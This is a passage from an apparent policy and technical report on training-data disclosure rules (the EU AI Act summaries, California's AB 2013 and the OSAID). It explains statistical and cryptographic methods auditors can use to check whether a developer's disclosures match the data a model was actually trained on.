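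A January 2026 search found four published summaries. These were scored along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
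| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Bielik lost marks because its list of public datasets referred readers to outside research papers. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The scoring can reward a false disclosure. When a provider answers "no" to a question such as whether it crawled the web, the assessors skip the follow-up questions so that it isn't penalised for leaving them blank. This is fair to honest providers. Bria AI states that it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail, and it got full marks for transparency in every section on sources. But a company that had crawled the web and falsely answered "no" would get the same marks, and would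 outscore an honest company that answered "yes" and then gave a vague list of websites. Blankvoort and colleagues include correctness among their criteria, but they judged it from the documents, without access to any training data.

### From five summaries to eighty

The largest developers delayed publishing training-data summaries until fines were about to become possible. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI, Google and Mistral released models in late 2025 with only brief passages on training data in their ordinary documentation. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published summaries using the template in March 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

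The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, kept counting the public summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August, gave an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. The table lists one graded model from each of nine large developers.

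| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades went to smaller developers, many of them open-source, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. The models without a summary included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

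In August the AI Accountability Lab found the same omissions in many summaries. Most providers named Common Crawl without specifying which dated snapshots they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were included. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domain names. Some statements did not commit the developer to anything. Microsoft, for example, said it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Google covered several quite different models in one document, so an auditor can't be sure which model a statement describes.

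OpenAI filled in nearly every box of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It discloses that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and it names one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists categories, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so a publisher can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI crawled its site. In the field for commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "other" instead of "yes" or "no" and explains that its partnerships may include access to private archives.

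Some entries are specific enough to test. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can search their server logs for its visits. OpenAI also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. To trace that data to its original sources, an auditor would also have to examine the training data of those three models.

### California's AB 2013

California took a different approach with Assembly Bill 2013, which applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. From 1 January 2026, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its 12 topics:

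1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
4. the types of data
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it, or it is all in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
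9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law has no general exemption for open-weight models or small companies. It also doesn't prescribe a format, so developers decide how much detail to give in each answer. OpenAI posted one summary for all its systems, listing broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI also listed broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator checking whether a model was trained on one of her drawings would find, at best, the name of a dataset and a range of dates.

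Comparing a company's disclosures can still raise useful questions. OpenAI says in its California disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018, but in its European summary for GPT-6 Astra it gives the crawl period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Both statements could be true if the European period counts old pages that someone else crawled, but the only crawler OpenAI names in that summary is GPTBot. An auditor would ask who collected the pages from 2013.

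xAI is trying to have the law struck down. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that compulsory disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. A federal judge refused in early March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government has more freedom to regulate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry.

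A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers still have to comply. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that xAI's arguments would also call into question California's and New York's laws on the safety of advanced AI.

The OSAID is safe from such a challenge because no government requires anyone to comply with it. But xAI's commercial complaint applies more strongly to the OSAID. The company told the court that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data to gather. The OSAID requires a full account and has no exception for trade secrets, so a company with xAI's worries would do without the open-source label.

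### The three rules compared

| Item | OSAID | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall detail | Enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | Comprehensive in scope, but not technically detailed | A high-level summary |
| Public datasets | List all, with where to get them | Name the large ones and describe the rest | Sources or owners |
| Crawled websites | Describe, with no unit set; list those publicly available | Crawler, dates and most relevant domain names | Sources or owners; no list of websites |
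| Licensed data | List what others can get, with where to get it, including for a fee | Whether there are licences, and for what kinds of content | Sources or owners, and whether bought or licensed |
| Other private data | Complete description | General description; names only if publicly known | Sources or owners, and types of data |
| Amount of data | "Scope", with no figure required | Three wide bands for each kind of data | Number of data points, in ranges |
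| Personal information | No separate item | Whether user data went in, and from which services | Whether the data includes any |
| Processing | Complete description, plus the code | Respect for opt-outs; removal of illegal content | Whether and why the developer processed the data |
| Sanction | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law |

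The OSAID requires the most detail in most rows, though not all, and has no sanctions. The EU template explicitly requires domain names, whereas a developer working under the OSAID can dispute whether it must itemise its crawl by website. California requires developers to state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work, which the OSAID covers only as part of a general description.

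The OSAID and the EU template differ most in how they treat the medical company's journal archive. The OSAID would require the company to identify the archive and say where to buy it, while the EU template would let it tick a box to confirm that it holds a licence for text.

### Specification, enforcement and impact

Shen and colleagues argued in January 2026 that laws like these fall short in specification, enforcement and impact. The impact gap is between what companies disclose and any real change in how they behave. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone at that time, so the European summaries offer an early test of the argument.

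One way to find specification gaps is to ask which disclosure would serve each goal while revealing the least. A truthful description is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model's data included any personal information. A writer who wants to know whether it included her own book needs a searchable index, which no current policy requires. Checking whether the data represents the whole population requires a large random sample or the full dataset.

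By this measure, Data Information does better than either law on public data, because an outsider who has the list of public sources and the filtering code can rebuild something close to a searchable index. For private data, the OSAID requires a more thorough description than the two laws do, but the hospital's patients couldn't search that description for their own records.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem of enforcement with nutrition labels, a common model for AI policy. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. It later stopped such sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Laboratories can measure the vitamins in food, but regulators have no comparable test for a company's account of its training data and few AI experts to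 develop one.

The European experience gives some reason to be less pessimistic. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in March but had done so by the time fines became possible, so the threat of a penalty, which the OSAID lacks, did produce documents. Judging by the average grades, the summaries don't yet contain much detail, and nobody has checked whether they are true.

Developers can also have a financial reason to disclose less. Under California's law, a missing or inadequate summary may cost $2,500 per violation, while US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally break the disclosure rule to avoid the larger risk. A developer that wants the open-source label has the same incentive and doesn't face the $2,500 penalty.

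The impact gap is probably narrower for Data Information than for the two laws. A disclosure changes little if readers can't understand it or have nothing better to choose. Ordinary ChatGPT users may be in that position, but a hospital's data team choosing a model to build on can read a technical description and switch to Apertus or Olmo if it dislikes what it finds. The description helps only if it is true, because a hospital that relies on a false one may reject the more honest developer.

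Disclosure rules can also encourage developers to list too much. After the United States made sesame a compulsory item on food labels, more products listed it, because companies face less risk from declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by listing every dataset it ever considered. If it used 12 sources and listed 100, including all 12, its disclosure would omit nothing, but only 12% of the listed sources would be ones it used. Readers would learn very little about the model. The OSAID requires a description of the data "used for training", so padding breaks the rule, but to prove it, an outsider would have to show that the developer did not use the other 88.

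### Errors that developers inherit

A developer can also publish a false disclosure in good faith. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those on popular hosting sites. The sites left out the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates of more than 50%. They often showed a licence more permissive than the one the creator had chosen.

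Such errors spread because people build datasets from other datasets. Suppose a university publishes a set of medical questions for non-commercial use only. Someone else merges it with ten other sets and uploads the result under a licence that allows any use. The medical company downloads the merged set, trains on it and copies the licence from the hosting page into its Data Information. The entry names the right dataset, the link works and the hash matches, but the company has unknowingly made a false claim that it had permission for commercial training.

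This entry would pass a document audit, and it would also pass a check against the hosting page, because both contain the same mistake. To find it, an auditor would have to trace each part of the merged set to its creator, as the Data Provenance Initiative did. The auditor could record the result in the SPDX format, which has separate fields for declared and concluded licences. The OSAID's requirement to describe provenance gives the auditor a starting point only if the developer describes the whole chain, not just the site where it downloaded the file.

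## Testing a disclosure against the finished model

Anyone who can run the model can look for traces of particular texts without the developer's help. The OSAID makes this easier by requiring developers to publish the weights. With the weights, an auditor can compute the probability the model gives to each token of any text, while users of a closed model may see only the text it writes.

The table lists the main kinds of test. Most can support an entry on the developer's list (accuracy) or expose a source missing from it (completeness), depending on which texts the auditor tests.

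| Test | What the auditor needs | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities; ideally a similar model trained without the text | Weak evidence that the developer used one listed document | Weak evidence that it used one unlisted document |
| Dataset inference | Usually token probabilities; comparable unused documents | Can support a listed source | Can expose an unlisted source that the auditor suspects |
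| Extraction | The model's output, or token probabilities | Can confirm texts that the model memorised | Can expose an unlisted text, though seldom an obscure one |
| Marker texts | Token probabilities; markers planted before training | Can confirm a listed source that carries markers | Can expose an unlisted source that carries markers |
| Tokenizer inference | The tokenizer only | Can contradict stated shares of languages or code | Can reveal an undeclared category, but not a named source |

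### Testing one document

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues studied how to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Their datasets included hospital discharge records, where a person's mere presence can be sensitive.

With a language model, the auditor starts from the fact that training makes the training text more predictable to the model. For a document d of n tokens, the auditor computes the average log-likelihood under the model M:

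L_M(d) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token. A high value doesn't prove much by itself, because any model will find a standard consent form predictable. The auditor therefore subtracts the same quantity under a reference model R, a similar model trained without the document:

S(d) = L_M(d) − L_R(d)

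The test flags the document as used if S(d) is above a chosen threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

true-positive rate = used documents flagged ÷ all used documents tested

false-positive rate = unused documents flagged ÷ all unused documents tested

A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document used in training scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

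Early results on language models looked good until researchers checked the comparison documents. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues re-examined a test that had scored an AUC of about 0.7 at distinguishing Wikipedia text from before 2023, which the model had seen, from later text. When they compared articles used in training with unused articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. When they replaced the used articles with older ones the model had never seen, the AUC was 0.7 again, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of the text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion.

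These tests used little compute, so a test that used more might still have worked. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out. Their test clearly beat chance, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model they trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. The test worked better when the training data was repeated. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they halved the dataset and went through it twice.

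The best-controlled experiment so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran a late stage of training for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They had a better reference model than any real auditor would have, because Ai2's own run of the same stage used the same data except for the insertions.

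Even so, the test had an AUC of 0.767 on new documents that the model saw once. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 3.8% of the documents used in training, or 8.8% with a refinement that allows for noise in each document's score. Without a reference model, no test flagged more than 1.6%. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test flagged 52% of short forum posts. It flagged 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs each. Developers also can't count on later training to hide the evidence, since 89% of the average effect remained after the stages that turn the model into an assistant.

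An auditor still shouldn't accuse a developer over one ordinary document. If the developer used 0.2% of the documents tested, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false positives at these rates.

### Testing a whole source

Many weak signals can add up. Suppose a second publisher suspects that the medical company trained on its journals, which aren't in the Data Information. The auditor has a test that flags 1% of unused documents and runs it on 1,000 of the publisher's articles. If the company used none of them, the auditor should expect 10 flags. If the articles are independent of each other, the standard deviation is

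√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.15

The test flags 100. That is 90 more than expected, or over 28 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

This result would change little if the flags were not fully independent. If the articles came in groups of ten near-copies that the test always flagged together, the standard deviation would be about 10, and the result would still be 9 standard deviations too high. An error in the 1% false-positive rate would matter much more. The auditor might have measured that rate on ordinary web pages, while the test flags 10% of medical articles that weren't used in training. In that case, an innocent company should expect 100 flags.

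To measure the right rate, the auditor needs medical articles of the same kind and date that the company didn't use. Articles published after the training run discuss newer drugs. Other publishers' articles from the right years may differ in style, and the company may have trained on them too.

Banaei and colleagues showed that a poorly chosen comparison can produce false positives. They compared 13 scientific papers that they had not inserted with unused forum posts. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on many other papers from the same archive, which made all such papers more predictable. Unused papers gained 0.042 in average log-likelihood, while inserting a paper added only about 0.023 more. Testing more papers wouldn't have helped, because they all shared the same bias. The medical company has the same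 problem, since training on the first publisher's 5 million articles would also make the second publisher's articles more predictable.

With properly matched documents, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting use, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model came from a separate run on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before the training stage began.

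Dataset inference turns this into a general procedure. The version by Maini and colleagues works as follows:

1. The claimant supplies the suspect texts and some unpublished texts of the same kind, such as drafts.
2. The auditor splits each set in half and runs many membership tests on the first halves.
3. The auditor fits a simple statistical model to learn which of these scores separate suspect from unpublished texts.
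4. The auditor applies it to the second halves and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

On the Pythia models, whose training data is known, the test distinguished text used in training from unused text in every part of the Pile, with no false positives, using only 1,000 texts. But its significance threshold was a lenient 0.1, at which it would wrongly implicate one in ten innocent developers even if the compared texts were perfectly matched.

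Results have been worse under less controlled conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports that three methods tried on 25 models gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. Maini's method wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, probably because the comparison questions differed from the benchmark questions in difficulty or style. It also failed to detect that all seven medical models tested had trained on questions from a medical licensing exam.

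A claimant could exploit this weakness. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that small differences between sets of blog posts caused false accusations, and warned that authors could deliberately supply mismatched drafts. It proposes that the auditor generate the comparison text with another model. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 documents per source, the method gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases. With generators trained on nearly all of each source, it was right in 23.

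Even a well-matched comparison may not distinguish one source from a very similar one. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) showed that an earlier form of the method could wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a dataset when its developer had used different data from the same distribution.

Some newer methods need only the model's written output, which would let auditors test closed models. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.979 for its method on a small Pythia model, against 0.789 for Maini's method. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection, so it might miss a company that used 40% of a journal archive.

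### Whether such a test can prove anything

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the problem goes deeper than bad comparison sets. For an accusation about a document x, the relevant false-positive rate is

Pr(the test flags x | the developer trained without x)

where the probability covers all the ways that training could have turned out. To measure it, an auditor would have to train the model many times without x. An outsider can't do that for a commercial model, because its training data is secret and each run is very expensive. Auditors instead measure how often the test flags other documents, which is a different quantity.

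Unpublished drafts don't solve this, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because so many people have written about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the novels.

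Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unused records that closely resemble used ones. In their example, an auditor presents such a test in court, and the defendant could discredit it by pointing to these errors. With text, it can also be unclear what counts as a match. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that an unused document may overlap heavily with the training data, while a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. If the medical company trained on paraphrased hospital notes, a test on the original notes could easily miss it.

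*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025), one of several replies to Zhang and colleagues, offers a method that limits the share of false identifications among the documents it selects. But its experiments include the Wikipedia benchmark on which Maini and colleagues had shown that a document's age can be mistaken for its use in training, so good results on that benchmark don't answer the objection.

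Rossi, Marek and colleagues gave a better reply in June 2026 in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. They use random strings that are already in the data, such as file hashes and shortened links. For each real string, they generate 127 others in the same format. If the model was not trained on the real string, that string's score should rank randomly among the 128. With 100 strings per source, they identified every source that the Pythia and OLMo developers had used, with no false positives. The generated strings must match the format of the real ones exactly, since even a difference in capitalization can cause false positives. The model may also have been trained on a string from another source, for instance if a programmer copied a hash from a code repository into a forum post. Many hospital notes probably contain no suitable strings.

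Open training recipes also weaken the objection. Zhang and colleagues assume that outsiders don't know the training data and can't retrain the model. If a model meets the OSAID, outsiders have the training code and a description of the data, and Banaei and colleagues found that a retrained reference model works almost as well as a perfect one. Their retrained model used exactly the same data mixture, though, and nobody outside the medical company could reproduce its mixture without the hospital notes.

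So the objection is most convincing for ordinary text and closed models. Even in those cases, an auditor who expected 10 flags and found 100 would have good reason to ask the company for its purchase records.

### Passages that the model can reproduce

An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by getting the model to reproduce a long passage. The auditor gives it the start of a passage and multiplies together the probabilities of the real tokens that follow:

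p = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x₅₀ | prompt, x₁ … x₄₉)

This product is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it would write the whole continuation only about 0.5% of the time.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it from the text before it. Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words. Meta's published description of Llama 3.1's training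 mix doesn't name any books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) showed that extraction can also work on commercial models, recovering two whole copyrighted books almost word for word.

A result like this rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show where the developer got the text. The model could have learned a few famous lines from reviews, or a whole novel from a pirated copy on a website in Common Crawl. A developer that listed only Common Crawl might therefore still have given a complete list.

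Failure to extract a text shows very little about whether the model was trained on it. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) found that extraction works better on popular books, which probably appear many times in the data. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 documents that the membership test flagged most strongly had been in the training data, but extracting even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts. An auditor might recover a famous textbook from the medical model, but probably not an obscure journal article that appeared only once in its training data.

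### Marker texts

Copyright holders can prepare for an audit by planting random text in their work before anyone trains on it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) is an early proposal of this kind. A publisher might choose a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the code of its web pages. After the model comes out, an auditor ranks the real number against others that the publisher could have chosen. If the model never saw it, and the number didn't influence anything else in the training data, then

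false-positive rate ≤ k/N

where N is the number of candidates and the test flags the marker if it ranks among the top k. With 1,000 candidates, a place in the top ten has at most a 1% chance of being a coincidence. The auditor doesn't need any comparable unused articles, because the unused numbers do that job. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence.

Getting the model to memorise the marker is difficult. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that the test's power depends on the marker's length and how many documents carry it. A developer can also filter out strange strings before training. A subtler approach is to favour certain words throughout a text, which leaves a statistical pattern that a model may learn. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors can detect this pattern when as little as 5% of the training text is marked. For the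 medical model that would be 17.5 billion tokens, which the publisher of a 40-billion-token archive could supply but a single author could not.

Markers could in principle also reveal how a developer got its data, which the other tests can't do. Suppose the publisher puts a different marker in each customer's copy. If the medical company trained on a pirated copy leaked from a university, a test of the model would detect the university's marker, even if the company had since bought its own licence.

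### What the tokenizer reveals

An auditor can get a rough picture of the data mix from the tokenizer without running the model. Most tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly join the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text, so the order of the merges records which pairs were most common. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a sign that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

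Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a calculation. They collect sample text for each category, such as English or Python, and count the pairs at every step. If αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ(q) is how often pair q appears in its sample, then the pair m that the tokenizer merged must satisfy

Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(q) for every other pair q

Thousands of merges give enough of these inequalities to estimate the shares closely. On tokenizers the researchers had trained themselves, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and a little over 1 point for mixtures of web pages, books, code and other kinds of text. They estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that books made up between 7% and 26% of the text behind each commercial tokenizer they studied.

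If the medical company listed no books but its tokenizer suggested that books made up 15% of the training data, an auditor would have good reason to ask why. The company might have a good explanation, because developers can train a tokenizer on different text from the model or reuse someone else's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. An auditor also can't use this method to distinguish licensed books from pirated ones.

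### What Data Information adds

A detailed disclosure makes these tests more useful, partly because it can help an auditor find comparison documents. In its strong disclosure, the medical company identifies 5 million journal articles, so an auditor can compare them with unlisted articles from the same journals and years. If the list is true, the listed articles should score higher. If both groups score the same, the test may be too weak, or the company may have used the unlisted articles too. A wide gap supports the list, provided the publisher didn't choose which articles to include by topic or quality.

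Precise entries also make it harder for a company to explain away a result. Suppose the model recites a textbook that isn't on the list. If the company has described its crawl only as "publicly available web pages", it can reply that the book was on one of them. If it has named three Common Crawl snapshots and published its filters, an auditor can apply the filters to those snapshots and search the remaining text for the book. If the book isn't there or in the other public sources, the company must have got it from a source that outsiders can't search or from one it left off the list.

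The training code and the list of sources also help an auditor train a reference model. The OSAID doesn't require developers to release checkpoints, which would take less compute to use than a reference model but would be a weaker substitute. It also doesn't require them to report how often they repeated each source, which strongly affects whether a test will work. Developers don't have to set aside a random sample of each source, as The Pile did, which would give auditors the documents they need that weren't used in training.

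### When a test finds nothing

*Training Witnesses* (2026), a paper on checking training as it happens, notes that statistical tests can usually establish only that a developer used certain data. The second publisher's articles show why. If the test flags 1% of unused articles and 3.8% of used ones, and the company secretly trained on 100 of the 1,000, the auditor should expect 12.8 flags, 9 from the 900 unused articles and 3.8 from the 100 used ones. The standard deviation is about 3, so the auditor couldn't tell this from the 10 flags expected if the company had used none of the articles. A result of 10 would be good evidence that the company hadn't used all 1,000, since using them all should have produced about 38 flags.

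A stronger test could detect more hidden use, but only for publishers the auditor thought to check. To rule out every other source, the auditor would need reliable records of everything that went into the training run.

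## Replaying the training run

An auditor who has the declared data and a good record of the training run can repeat part of the training and see whether it gives the recorded result. This could settle questions that tests on a finished model can't. If every step gives the recorded result on the declared data, no undeclared source went into that run.

Replaying a training run resembles a reproducible build, in which outsiders recompile a program and compare hashes. But with ordinary training software, the hashes differ even when the developer is honest.

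### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The answer depends on where it starts:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first sum, the computer adds each 0.4 to 100 separately and rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. In the second, it adds the two 0.4s together first, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101.

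Training involves a huge number of these sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most developers train on, splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results in a pattern that varies between chip designs. An ordinary processor adds the numbers in order. *OPEN-1B* describes several other causes. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Different makers' random-number generators produce different sequences from the same starting value, or seed.

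Each rounding difference affects only the last digits of a number. But every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so two runs that began identically drift apart. Most training frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it is guaranteed to give the same result only on the same machine with the same software.

An auditor can deal with this by accepting near matches or by requiring software that makes all hardware do the arithmetic the same way.

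### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, took the first approach. They had ownership disputes in mind, where someone has to show that they trained a model instead of stealing it. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the settings and which examples went into each step. In the simplest form of training, a step follows the rule

W_t = W_{t−1} − η × g(W_{t−1}, B_t)

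where W_t is the full set of weights after step t, B_t is the batch of examples used in that step, g is the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The auditor picks a step, loads the earlier weights, runs the recorded batch through them and gets new weights W′_t. The step passes if the distance between W′_t and the recorded W_t is less than a small threshold δ. Checking one step at a time stops the rounding differences from building up. The researchers set δ at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained separately on the same data with the same settings, according to *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a post on their blog, cleverhans.

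Replaying the run can show at most that the record is probably genuine, because the auditor reruns only a sample of the steps and the threshold leaves some room for cheating. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Other researchers later showed they could forge some of these early proofs, including ones that supported false claims about the dataset.

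Even without those flaws, the scheme would be too weak for a data audit because it only makes a forgery as expensive as training. That deters a thief, who wants to avoid the expense of training. But a developer that trained on pirated books has already paid for one run and might be willing to pay for a second to get a clean record.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on the harder problem of designing a check that would hold up against a developer willing to spend heavily on deception. In their scheme, the developer gives the whole dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints to an auditor, who keeps them secret.

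The developer must also shuffle the data with a seed calculated from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, H is a hash function, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and so the whole order. A developer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and keep the old checkpoints, because the checkpoints would show traces of an order that doesn't match the new seed.

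Those traces come from short-term memorisation. For a document d and weights W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average error on held-out documents − error on d

Choi and colleagues found that M tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fades. An auditor can test a few documents from each stretch of training and check whether the peaks match the order in the record. With 1% of the documents, this test and the seed check together take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The auditor also looks for stretches where the weights moved unusually far, and retrains some of them to check whether the resulting weights are close enough to the original ones.

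The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one, the researchers played a developer who secretly added text to a single stretch of training, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% of computer code. The memorisation test missed the addition because the auditor didn't have the hidden text to test. But the weights had changed more than usual, and retraining that stretch exposed the addition. In another experiment, the developer claimed to have used data that it had skipped. The memorisation test alone could distinguish accurately reported stretches from those where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

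The accuracy of a disclosure is therefore easier to check than its completeness, even when the auditor has the developer's full records. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. If the medical company had mixed in 350 million tokens of pirated textbooks, 0.1% of its training text, the effect on any one stretch of training might well fall within the tolerance. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know that data in advance and so can't calculate a seed from it. The researchers call their checks heuristic because nobody has proved that a cleverer forgery is impossible.

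### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can remove both the tolerance and the need to show anyone the data. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment, much like a hash, ties the developer to one version without revealing anything useful about it. The developer then turns each training step into a huge set of equations and proves that the committed data, the old weights and the new weights satisfy all of them. The checker's random challenges make it practically impossible for a false answer to pass.

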